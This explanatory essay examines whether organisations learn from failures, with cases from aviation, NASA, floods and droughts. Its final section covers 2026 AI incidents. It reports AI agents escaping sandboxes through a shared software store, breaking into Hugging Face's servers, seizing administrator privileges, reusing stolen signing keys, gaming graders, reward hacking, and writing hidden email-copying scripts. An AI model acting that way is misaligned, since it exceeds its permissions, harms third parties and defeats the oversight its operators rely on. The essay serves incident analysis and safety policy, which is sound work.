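Even if some systems gain from disorder, they may not be worth having. Kovalenko and Sornette go through seven of Taleb's contrasts between fragile and antifragile systems and argue that the antifragile one is always less productive. Hunter-gatherers cannot feed as many people as farmers, artisans produce less than factories, and oral tradition cannot store as much knowledge as books. They make similar arguments about trial-and-error research, decentralised states, rules of thumb and the reputations of artists.

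The argument is strong for farming and factories but weaker elsewhere. Switzerland, for example, is decentralised and among the richest countries in the world. Taleb also has evidence from research. The *Book Review* quotes his report that twenty years of screening more than 144,000 plant extracts produced no approved cancer drug, while researchers had found a major group of such drugs by chance in the late 1950s. Kovalenko and Sornette point out that organised science has produced far more knowledge in a few decades than tinkerers did over many centuries. But organised science has also had far more people and money, so the difference in output does not show which method is more productive.

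Kovalenko and Sornette also argue that on Taleb's reasoning a beggar is in an ideal position, because he has little to lose and almost any change would help him. Alexander similarly notes that a dying cancer patient can reasonably try a risky experimental drug, while a healthy person has far more to lose from one. In that sense the patient is antifragile and the healthy person fragile, but nobody would choose to be the patient. A country could likewise become less exposed to AI failures by becoming too poor to buy much AI. So "antifragile" does not mean "good", though Taleb often uses it that way.

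The best reply to the cost objection is that an economy that produces less each year can produce more in total if it lasts longer. Suppose one economy produces 100 units a year but has a 2 per cent chance each year of a collapse that ends production for good, while another produces 80 units with a 0.1 per cent chance. Over ten years, the first can expect to produce about 900 units and the second about 800. Over fifty years, the first can expect about 3,100 and the second about 3,900. Comparing only ordinary years would miss the second economy's advantage. Kovalenko and Sornette accept the principle, since they recommend reserves, spare capacity and alternative suppliers, and regret that firms competing on cost are reluctant to pay for them.

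Whether slower growth is worth accepting for a lower risk of collapse depends on the actual odds. Alexander gives Taleb's example of two brothers, a banker with a steady salary and a taxi driver whose income varies. The banker may lose everything in one day, but Alexander points out that investment bankers earn a lot partly to compensate them for that risk. Taleb's advice to prefer the taxi makes sense only if people systematically underestimate rare disasters, so that the banker's extra pay is too small. That may well be true of AI, where nobody has a long record from which to estimate the odds. But the slower economy in the earlier example does better because it is less likely to collapse, and it would do better even if it never gained from a shock.

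## What organisations and governments learn from failures

Unlike a muscle, which repairs itself automatically, an airline or a government ends up stronger after a failure only if people find out what went wrong and change something. Researchers have studied how often this happens among airlines, rocket programmes, hospitals and flood authorities, whose records go back much further than those of AI incidents. Many improved after failures, but the evidence is weaker for small failures than for large ones, and a near miss can make people more careless.

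### How an incident becomes a safeguard

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

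The crash and the reforms that followed illustrate six steps between an incident and better protection:

1. Somebody has to detect the problem. A crew that misses a mountain in thick cloud may never know how close it came.

2. The person who noticed has to report it to someone who can use the information. Since 1976 NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential system for reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

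3. Somebody has to investigate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the FAA, whose own rules or controllers may have been at fault. It cannot fine anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

4. The investigators have to identify the right causes. After the TWA crash, the board's members disagreed about how much to blame the controllers, but they traced the crew's decision to unclear procedures. If they had stopped at the crew's error, the next crew would have received the same ambiguous instruction.

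5. Somebody has to make a change. The NTSB can only recommend one, so this step depends on the FAA, the airlines and the manufacturers. After the crash, the FAA clarified the procedures and required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when the ground is too close.

6. The organisation has to retain the change after the people who remember the accident have left. A warning device keeps working as long as mechanics maintain it, whereas instructors have to teach a procedure again to every new class of pilots.

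*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) treats a chain like this as an "incident learning system" and argues that many disasters happened because organisations had ignored earlier warning incidents. A failure at any step wastes the work done at the others. If each of the six steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, about 53 per cent of incidents lead to a lasting change, compared with about 12 per cent if each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

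### What airlines learned from their accidents

American Airlines had about 25 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and about 4 in the early 1980s, and other large carriers' rates fell as well. But aircraft, engines and weather forecasts also improved over the same period, so the decline does not prove that airlines were learning from their accidents.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, looked for learning more directly by studying 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. In American aviation, an accident causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. They tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents in the current year, after allowing for its size,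 age and profits and the whole industry's experience.

They were most interested in whether an airline's earlier troubles had varied causes. Two readers sorted the causes in the NTSB's reports into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error. The researchers then calculated variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. H is 0 if every cause is of the same kind and 1.39 if there are four kinds in equal shares. They weighted recent years more heavily than older ones.

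The variety of causes behind an airline's past events mattered more than the number of events. The average rate was about 4.1 events per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose past events had causes one standard deviation more varied had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. Those with one standard deviation more past events had about 0.2 fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance once the model included variety. The two measures are closely correlated and so hard to separate precisely, but the study offers little support for the idea that airlines became safer simply by having more mishaps.

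An airline executive whom Haunschild and Sullivan interviewed described how having different kinds of accidents can help an airline learn. One of his airline's pilots took off without removing ice from the plane, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew repaired another plane but forgot to replace the covers on its engine drives, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Because the two accidents were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common instead of blaming a pilot for one and a mechanic for the other. It found that it had been pressing everyone to depart on time.

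Repeated failures of the same kind taught much less. Among accidents and incidents with a single cause, each earlier event of a given type was associated with about 16 per cent fewer later events of that type. In the full sample, which included events with several causes, past errors of a given type did not reduce later errors of that type. This limits what simple incidents can teach, because serious accidents often involve several failures at once. In a 1997 accident at Southwest Airlines, for example, birds stalled an engine, the pilot abandoned the take-off incorrectly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain. The airline had not trained its crew to work together in an emergency.

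Among the largest airlines, by contrast, the variety of an airline's own mishaps had no measurable effect on its mishap rate, but the rate fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines have better access to the industry's data and whole departments to analyse it. If so, an organisation can learn from failures it hasn't suffered, and its own failures help it only by adding to what it can learn from everyone else's. But it still has to act on what it learns. British Airways recommended changes to a part near Concorde's wheels in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made those changes.

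It remains uncertain whether minor incidents helped airlines avoid major accidents. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed accidents and incidents separately, they used past accidents to predict accidents and past incidents to predict incidents, so those analyses did not test whether past incidents led to fewer accidents. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse alone. Reports may also change without any change in safety. The researchers point out that recorded pilot errors could have declined because investigators became less inclined to blame pilots.

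### Rockets, transplants and a statistical trap

Rocket launches offer a cleaner test in one respect, because it is clear whether a satellite reached orbit. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied launch organisations. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while successes brought no similar improvement.

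Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had gained from successes. If the loss continued at the same rate, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years.

According to strategy+business, the size of the failure also mattered, because organisations were poor at learning from small failures and near misses. This is a reason to doubt that minor incidents will prepare a society for major ones. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a large one, though he does not recommend seeking out failure.

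Many studies of this kind, including Madsen and Desai's, predict the next outcome from two running totals, the successes so far and the failures so far. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates that this method finds learning even in random data. If a rocket fails at random once in a hundred launches, for example, its total of successes grows between failures, so each failure comes when that total is at its highest for the stretch. The method therefore tends to estimate that successes make failure more likely, and it compensates by attributing the good launches after each failure to the effect of past failures. The usual significance test also fails, because it doesn't account for the way running totals drift over time.

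The paper then applies the method to American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. In the real records, hospitals seemed to learn from such deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as strong when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones.

They recommend looking at only a few recent outcomes and counting either successes or failures, not both. In an analysis of this kind, covering more than 111,000 transplants, a patient was about 70 per cent *more* likely to die within a day if the previous patient at the same hospital had done so. The estimate is imprecise, and a tired team or a faulty machine may have affected both operations. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, generally made no detectable difference. The test would not detect learning at a hospital that took a year to change its procedures, so it does not rule out slower learning.

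Madsen and Desai's main result, that failures help and successes do not, resembles the pattern that the method produces from random data. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* does not call such results wrong, because each study adjusts the method in its own way, but the results are no longer strong evidence. The criticism weakens Haunschild and Sullivan's study, which the paper also lists, less because they used a three-year window instead of running totals since the start, and their main finding concerns variety, not the number of failures.

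People who observe organisations from the inside have long been more pessimistic. The paper quotes Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who studies how teams handle mistakes. Executives tell her that perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of the failures in their organisations are blameworthy, but that they treat 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy, so employees keep many failures to themselves. In a study of hospital nursing, Edmondson and Anita Tucker found that hospitals were not learning from the problems and errors that their staff met every day. These failures were common, small and mostly survivable, which is the kind that organisations should learn most from according to the optimistic view.

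### How a near miss can reassure people

NASA had many chances to learn about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle *Columbia*. Its engineers had originally required that no foam insulation break off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, but the board that investigated the accident found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which there were pictures. The shuttle came home safely each time, and managers began to think of foam loss as a repair job between flights.

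In October 2002 a piece of foam hit and damaged one of the shuttle *Atlantis*'s booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Three months later another piece struck *Columbia*'s left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. This time, according to strategy+business, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai says NASA reacted differently to the two strikes because it counted the *Atlantis* flight as a success.

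The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same process in her study of the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, in which another seven astronauts died. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and engineers gradually came to accept damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether near misses make individuals more willing to take risks. In one experiment, participants decided whether to take a risk with a simulated vehicle on Mars. Everyone received the same data on how likely the vehicle was to fail, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the risky option more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk they feel. They argue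 that people see a near miss as a success, so they feel safer even when the odds have not changed.

When the odds are unknown, a safe outcome can be a good reason to lower one's estimate of a danger. An engineer might think it equally likely that foam destroys a shuttle on 1 per cent of flights or on 10 per cent. After ten safe landings, she should lower the chance that the higher figure is right from 50 per cent to 28. The experiment is persuasive because the participants already knew the odds. In real cases, a near miss also provides evidence for a higher estimate. *Atlantis* landed safely, which was reassuring, but the dent in its booster showed that foam could hit the vehicle hard enough to damage it. NASA gave the landing too much weight relative to the dent.

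Some near misses have the opposite effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when they lead to complacency and when to action, using situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. The security writer Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the paper's finding that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but are more likely to protect themselves when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a man whose empty car is hit by a falling tree in a storm can think that nobody was hurt, or that he had been sitting in it ten minutes earlier.

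Managers can influence which of these interpretations people adopt. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. When leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses instead of treating them as successes. This evidence comes from real missions rather than a game, but it concerns only recognition. NASA would still have had to find the cause of each problem and correct it.

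### When governments act, and how soon the protection lapses

Governments have an added problem because they usually need public support to act. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls a sudden, rare and harmful event a "focusing event" if the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he examined how such events changed American policy. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

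A disaster is more likely to change policy if somebody has a solution ready. Birkland found that earthquakes drew more useful attention to prevention than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were better organised and had long been promoting stricter building standards. Small incidents are less likely to change policy. A divided legislature will not pass a bill because an error delayed a few operations, though an official who already has the power to change a rule might do so.

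A government can adopt new policy after a failure without having learned anything from it. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), Birkland argues that officials often publish "lessons learned" mainly to show that they have done something. They may do so before anybody has established the cause, and they may recommend measures they already favoured. Counting the reports and laws that follow an incident can therefore greatly overstate how well a country learns.

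Protection that depends on people's attention fades quickly. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood, then fell back to its earlier level within about a decade, although the physical danger remained. Like the largest airlines, some communities also learned from others' misfortune. In communities that had not flooded but watched the same television stations as flooded ones, the number of policies rose by about a third as much.

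*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan et al., 2012) found that the typical household kept its flood insurance for only two to four years. Some had moved, and others probably decided that they had paid for nothing. A family that buys insurance after a flood and cancels it after three dry years has learned something, but it will be uninsured if another flood comes in the fourth year.

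An organisation can repeat its mistakes even after a catastrophe. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the seals and reorganised its safety staff. Seventeen years later, the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional failures behind the earlier disaster. The new seals worked, but managers had again accepted a known fault because it had not yet killed anyone.

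### When the next event is larger

Floods and droughts provide the best available test of whether lessons from one event carry over to a larger one. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. Experts used a five-point scale, from a large decrease to a large increase, to rate how each of four things changed between the first event and the second: the severity of the event, the people and property exposed, their vulnerability, and the total harm, including deaths, financial losses and disruption.

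In 80 per cent of the pairs, people were less vulnerable the second time. They had better warnings, for instance, or had practised evacuations. Whether this was enough depended heavily on the size of the second event:

| Second event compared with the first | Pairs | Less harm | About the same harm | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally or less severe | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Somewhat more severe | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
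| Much more severe | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

In eight of the 18 pairs in the top row with less harm, the second event was about as severe as the first, so milder weather cannot explain the improvement. These pairs are good evidence that societies can get better at handling a disaster of a size they have already met. The evidence that the earlier disaster caused the improvement is weaker, because the study has no comparison group of places that missed the first event, and vulnerability to floods and droughts was falling worldwide. Between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, human vulnerability fell about 6.5-fold and economic vulnerability about fivefold.

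None of the seven places hit by a much more severe event suffered less harm than before. In Malmö, Sweden, a rainstorm expected about once in 24 years caused €6 million in damage. A few years later, in 2014, a storm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers and caused €66 million in damage. After a two-year drought in 2003 and 2004, Cape Town added a dam and made plans to limit water use. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years and nearly emptied the city's reserves.

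Kreibich and colleagues offer two explanations. First, levees, sewers and reservoirs work only up to the size of event that engineers designed them for. A levee may keep damage close to zero until the water reaches the top, but losses then rise steeply. Second, people tend to prepare after a disaster instead of before it, and they give too much weight to the kind of event they have experienced. Protection can also add to the eventual loss, because a new levee may encourage people to build houses behind it and a new reservoir may encourage farmers to plant crops that need more water.

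In the two pairs of floods that broke the pattern, governments did far more after the first flood than repair the damage. Barcelona spent about €136 million on drains and other structures after a flood in 1995, and the city and region improved their forecasts and emergency response. A somewhat more severe storm in 2018 did €3.5 million of damage, compared with €33.6 million in 1995. After the Danube flood of 2002, Germany and Austria invested about €3.6 billion, changed building codes, reorganised their warning services and cooperated more closely across the border. A larger flood in 2013 cost €2.3 billion, compared with €4 billion in 2002.

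The defences cost more than the fall in damage from one flood to the next, which was about €30 million in Barcelona and €1.7 billion on the Danube. This comparison understates their benefit, because the second floods were more severe and would have done more damage than the first if nothing had changed. The defences should also help for decades. Whether the cities and countries gained overall depends on future floods and on whether they would have built the same defences without the first disaster. The Danube is also a poor example of learning at low cost, because the first flood there, in 2002, was one of the most expensive in European history.

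A small failure can protect against a large one when both have the same cause. Near Dulles, the United crew and the TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and luck decided which of them hit the mountain. Anything that would have prevented the first event would also have prevented the second. Similarly, the foam that hit *Atlantis* and the foam that destroyed *Columbia* came from the same part of the tank, so a proper investigation in 2002 might have saved seven lives. In Malmö, however, the larger storm exceeded the capacity of the sewers, which the smaller one had tested less severely. City engineers could have repaired every fault from the earlier storm and still had sewers that were too narrow for the later one.

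In the cases where people learned from small failures, they treated them as failures even though the harm was small, and they could report them without ruining their careers. The causes varied enough that someone looked beyond the last person to touch the controls, and an organisation with money and authority then changed the equipment or the rules. Aviation built these arrangements over decades, and its reporting system was set up in response to 92 deaths rather than a near miss.

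Preparing for an event larger than any so far requires calculation as well as experience. Engineers can work out what a levee will do if the river rises a metre above the record, and a city can rehearse the evacuation. Kreibich and colleagues think the measures that worked in Barcelona and on the Danube might also work against unprecedented events if governments took them in advance. A minor flood may persuade voters to pay for such preparations, but engineers learn little from it about how the river will behave a metre above the record.

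## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running programs or browsing the web. OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things on a smaller scale since May, so the incident is an unusually direct test of whether small failures prepare an organisation for larger ones.

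### The break-in and its discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explains that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. But all the agents could install software from the same internal store, which they used to leave messages for one another. On 8 July they exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

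Between 11 and 13 July the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in its software and login details that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of source code. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more harm.

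Hugging Face noticed first and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents were still extending their access. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found login details that the agents had taken, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. More than eleven days had passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

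OpenAI also invited two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why so many ended then, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so its staff did not end the runs to stop it.

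Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

METR and OpenAI describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to copy. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed a grader would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI had not built that check, so submitting those answers would have succeeded. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that already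 have them and want to fool the grader.

METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's but covers less. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they call unreliable, and let OpenAI remove confidential information. They did not examine the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the main evidence on those is OpenAI's own statements.

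### Two months of smaller failures

On 8 May an agent in a training run had a task that needed online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the software store and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents found the note and began replying. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

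On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and discovered that agents were using the store to communicate, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Investigators then found that agents had given themselves administrator privileges on it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the route the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

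The small failures involved the same store and the same improvised messages as the large one, and similar impossible tasks, so the lesson should have carried over more easily than most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance when they repaired the store. The staff on call had found out about it nine days earlier, but the information, like the warning that never reached TWA's pilots, did not get to the people who needed it.

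The repair was also too narrow, because OpenAI fixed a flaw in the software without changing the conditions that led agents to look for one. The rebuilt store went online early on 6 July, and about 47 hours later agents reached the internet through it again by a different route.

Meanwhile, the agents had become better at escaping, and had learned much more from the small failures than OpenAI had. When an agent in training completed a task by exploiting a flaw, it received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review of one training run found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on, and that their most serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was running.

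Earlier agents had also left a stolen signing key and code for forging administrators' passes in the store. On 19 July, agents from a different model found both and used them to regain control of the store. An incident can therefore increase the risk of another even when nobody copies a model.

### Which responses the incident caused

Some of the measures that governments and companies took around this time had other causes, and two had begun before anyone knew about the incident:

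| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legally binding? | Carried out? | Caused by the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's central bank proposes that banks be able to shut off AI models | 24 June | Not as a draft | Put out for consultation | No, it came first |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | Announced 18 August | No | Yes, for two weeks | Partly |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and riskier training | Reported 31 August | No | Yes, and mostly ended by then | Indirectly |
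| OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | 9 September | No | A proposal only | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September | No | Yes, until 1 October | No, a later escape caused it |
| Six companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | No | Signed, with little time to show results | Unclear |
| The Federal Trade Commission investigates AI companies | Confirmed 30 September | Could lead to binding orders | Under way | No, it began earlier |

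OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI said it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds a second cause, early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI might have slowed down for that reason alone. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

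The White House accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has more power because it can demand documents. An official confirmed the FTC's investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the July incident involving Hugging Face. The investigation therefore does not count as a lesson from that incident.

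OpenAI also asked for stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's chief of global affairs, called for mandatory safety requirements that depend on what a model can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. The same month, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. If the company that wants to train a model also writes and approves the safety case, the case's value depends on whether outsiders can examine the evidence.

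By late November none of these measures appears to have created a new legal duty. The clearest changes were inside the companies.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most important change may be a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish, within 30 minutes of being notified of a serious alert, that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's expanded monitoring covers agents' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. The company is also adding separate layers of protection around its sandboxes and deciding in advance who can halt an experiment.

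OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the July agents had done, and a monitor that catches a familiar attack can still miss a new one. OpenAI also says that many of its methods for making models better behaved were in development well before July. If the incident brought a safeguard forward from December to August, the gain is only four extra months of protection.

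The incident had its clearest benefit at another company. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records and found three earlier incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It reported them on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online.

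Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run. It also asked outside evaluators to check that every task is solvable and to state clearly what an agent may not touch. OpenAI had also found that impossible tasks encouraged agents to cheat. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training Anthropic had paused were running again, though some riskier training environments still awaited checks.

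The same post also describes work that Anthropic did before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of one model's training after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic did all this without a public disaster to prompt it, but admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, until the July incidents exposed the gap.

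After the incidents, Anthropic also ran an experiment on their cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then gave it simulated tasks resembling the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model behaved much less badly before this training, and so did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding models for cheating in training makes them more willing to do harm, though Anthropic does not claim that this was the only cause of the incidents. Anthropic learned something useful without the model breaking into anyone's real systems.

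Some of the lesson from Hugging Face may have spread to banks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* cites reports that some American banks have limited their AI agents' access and are checking how they would halt an agent that overstepped its authority. The banks have learned something if those restrictions stay in place, but the reports do not establish how many banks have acted or for how long.

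### What happened next

On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but only for 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until three weeks later, on 23 October.

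The September escape suggests limited progress. OpenAI began the pause on about the day of the escape, whereas in July its agents had been online for more than eleven days before the alert. But the September escape was smaller, and one quick response does not show that the next will be quick. The August report had also warned that human configuration errors often open security gaps, but the warning did not prevent such an error from causing the next escape.

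During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its strengthened environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses before resuming training, and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The exercise is better evidence than a written plan, but it also showed how much the August repairs had missed.

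One discovery from the exercise benefited people outside OpenAI. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, that attackers could use to run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without realising its importance, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Any organisation that installs the update is safer against human attackers as well as AI agents.

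Outside investigators have found further weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

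OpenAI has also kept finding old incidents. Since July, it has reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour. In one case, agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not report it to Australia until 10 September. A government cannot fix a weakness or warn patients about an intrusion it does not know about.

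On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, a safety measure created a new risk. The disclosure of this near miss is a good sign, since organisations often keep quiet about failures that hurt nobody.

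Incidents elsewhere suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own. Some of these events happened before July, so they do not all count as failures to learn from the Hugging Face incident. In judging whether companies learned from it, when an agent misbehaved matters more than when a company announced it.

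### What incident counts and legal reports can show

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts reported incidents in which AI systems escape their operators' control. It found 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. If the March figure also covers thirty days, the totals are about 339 and 315. If incidents occurred independently and the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

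The number of recorded incidents could rise without AI becoming less safe. If the number of agents in use had doubled between March and August, incidents per agent would have fallen by almost half. Publicity also leads people to report more, and a company that searches its old records will find events it previously missed. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could make a database look worse even though they partly reflect better detection. The count could also fall because companies had stopped looking for incidents.

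Databases that rely on news coverage also have to decide which failures AI caused. In November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, and the American homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. A database that recorded the rumours as incidents would have shown a false rise in AI incidents.

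Incident databases are more useful for finding patterns than for measuring trends. If ten hospitals report that the same AI scribe invents drug use, its supplier knows what to investigate, even if a hundred others have reported nothing. To measure improvement, researchers would also need to know how many agents were running, for how long and with what access. Companies have those figures but seldom publish them.

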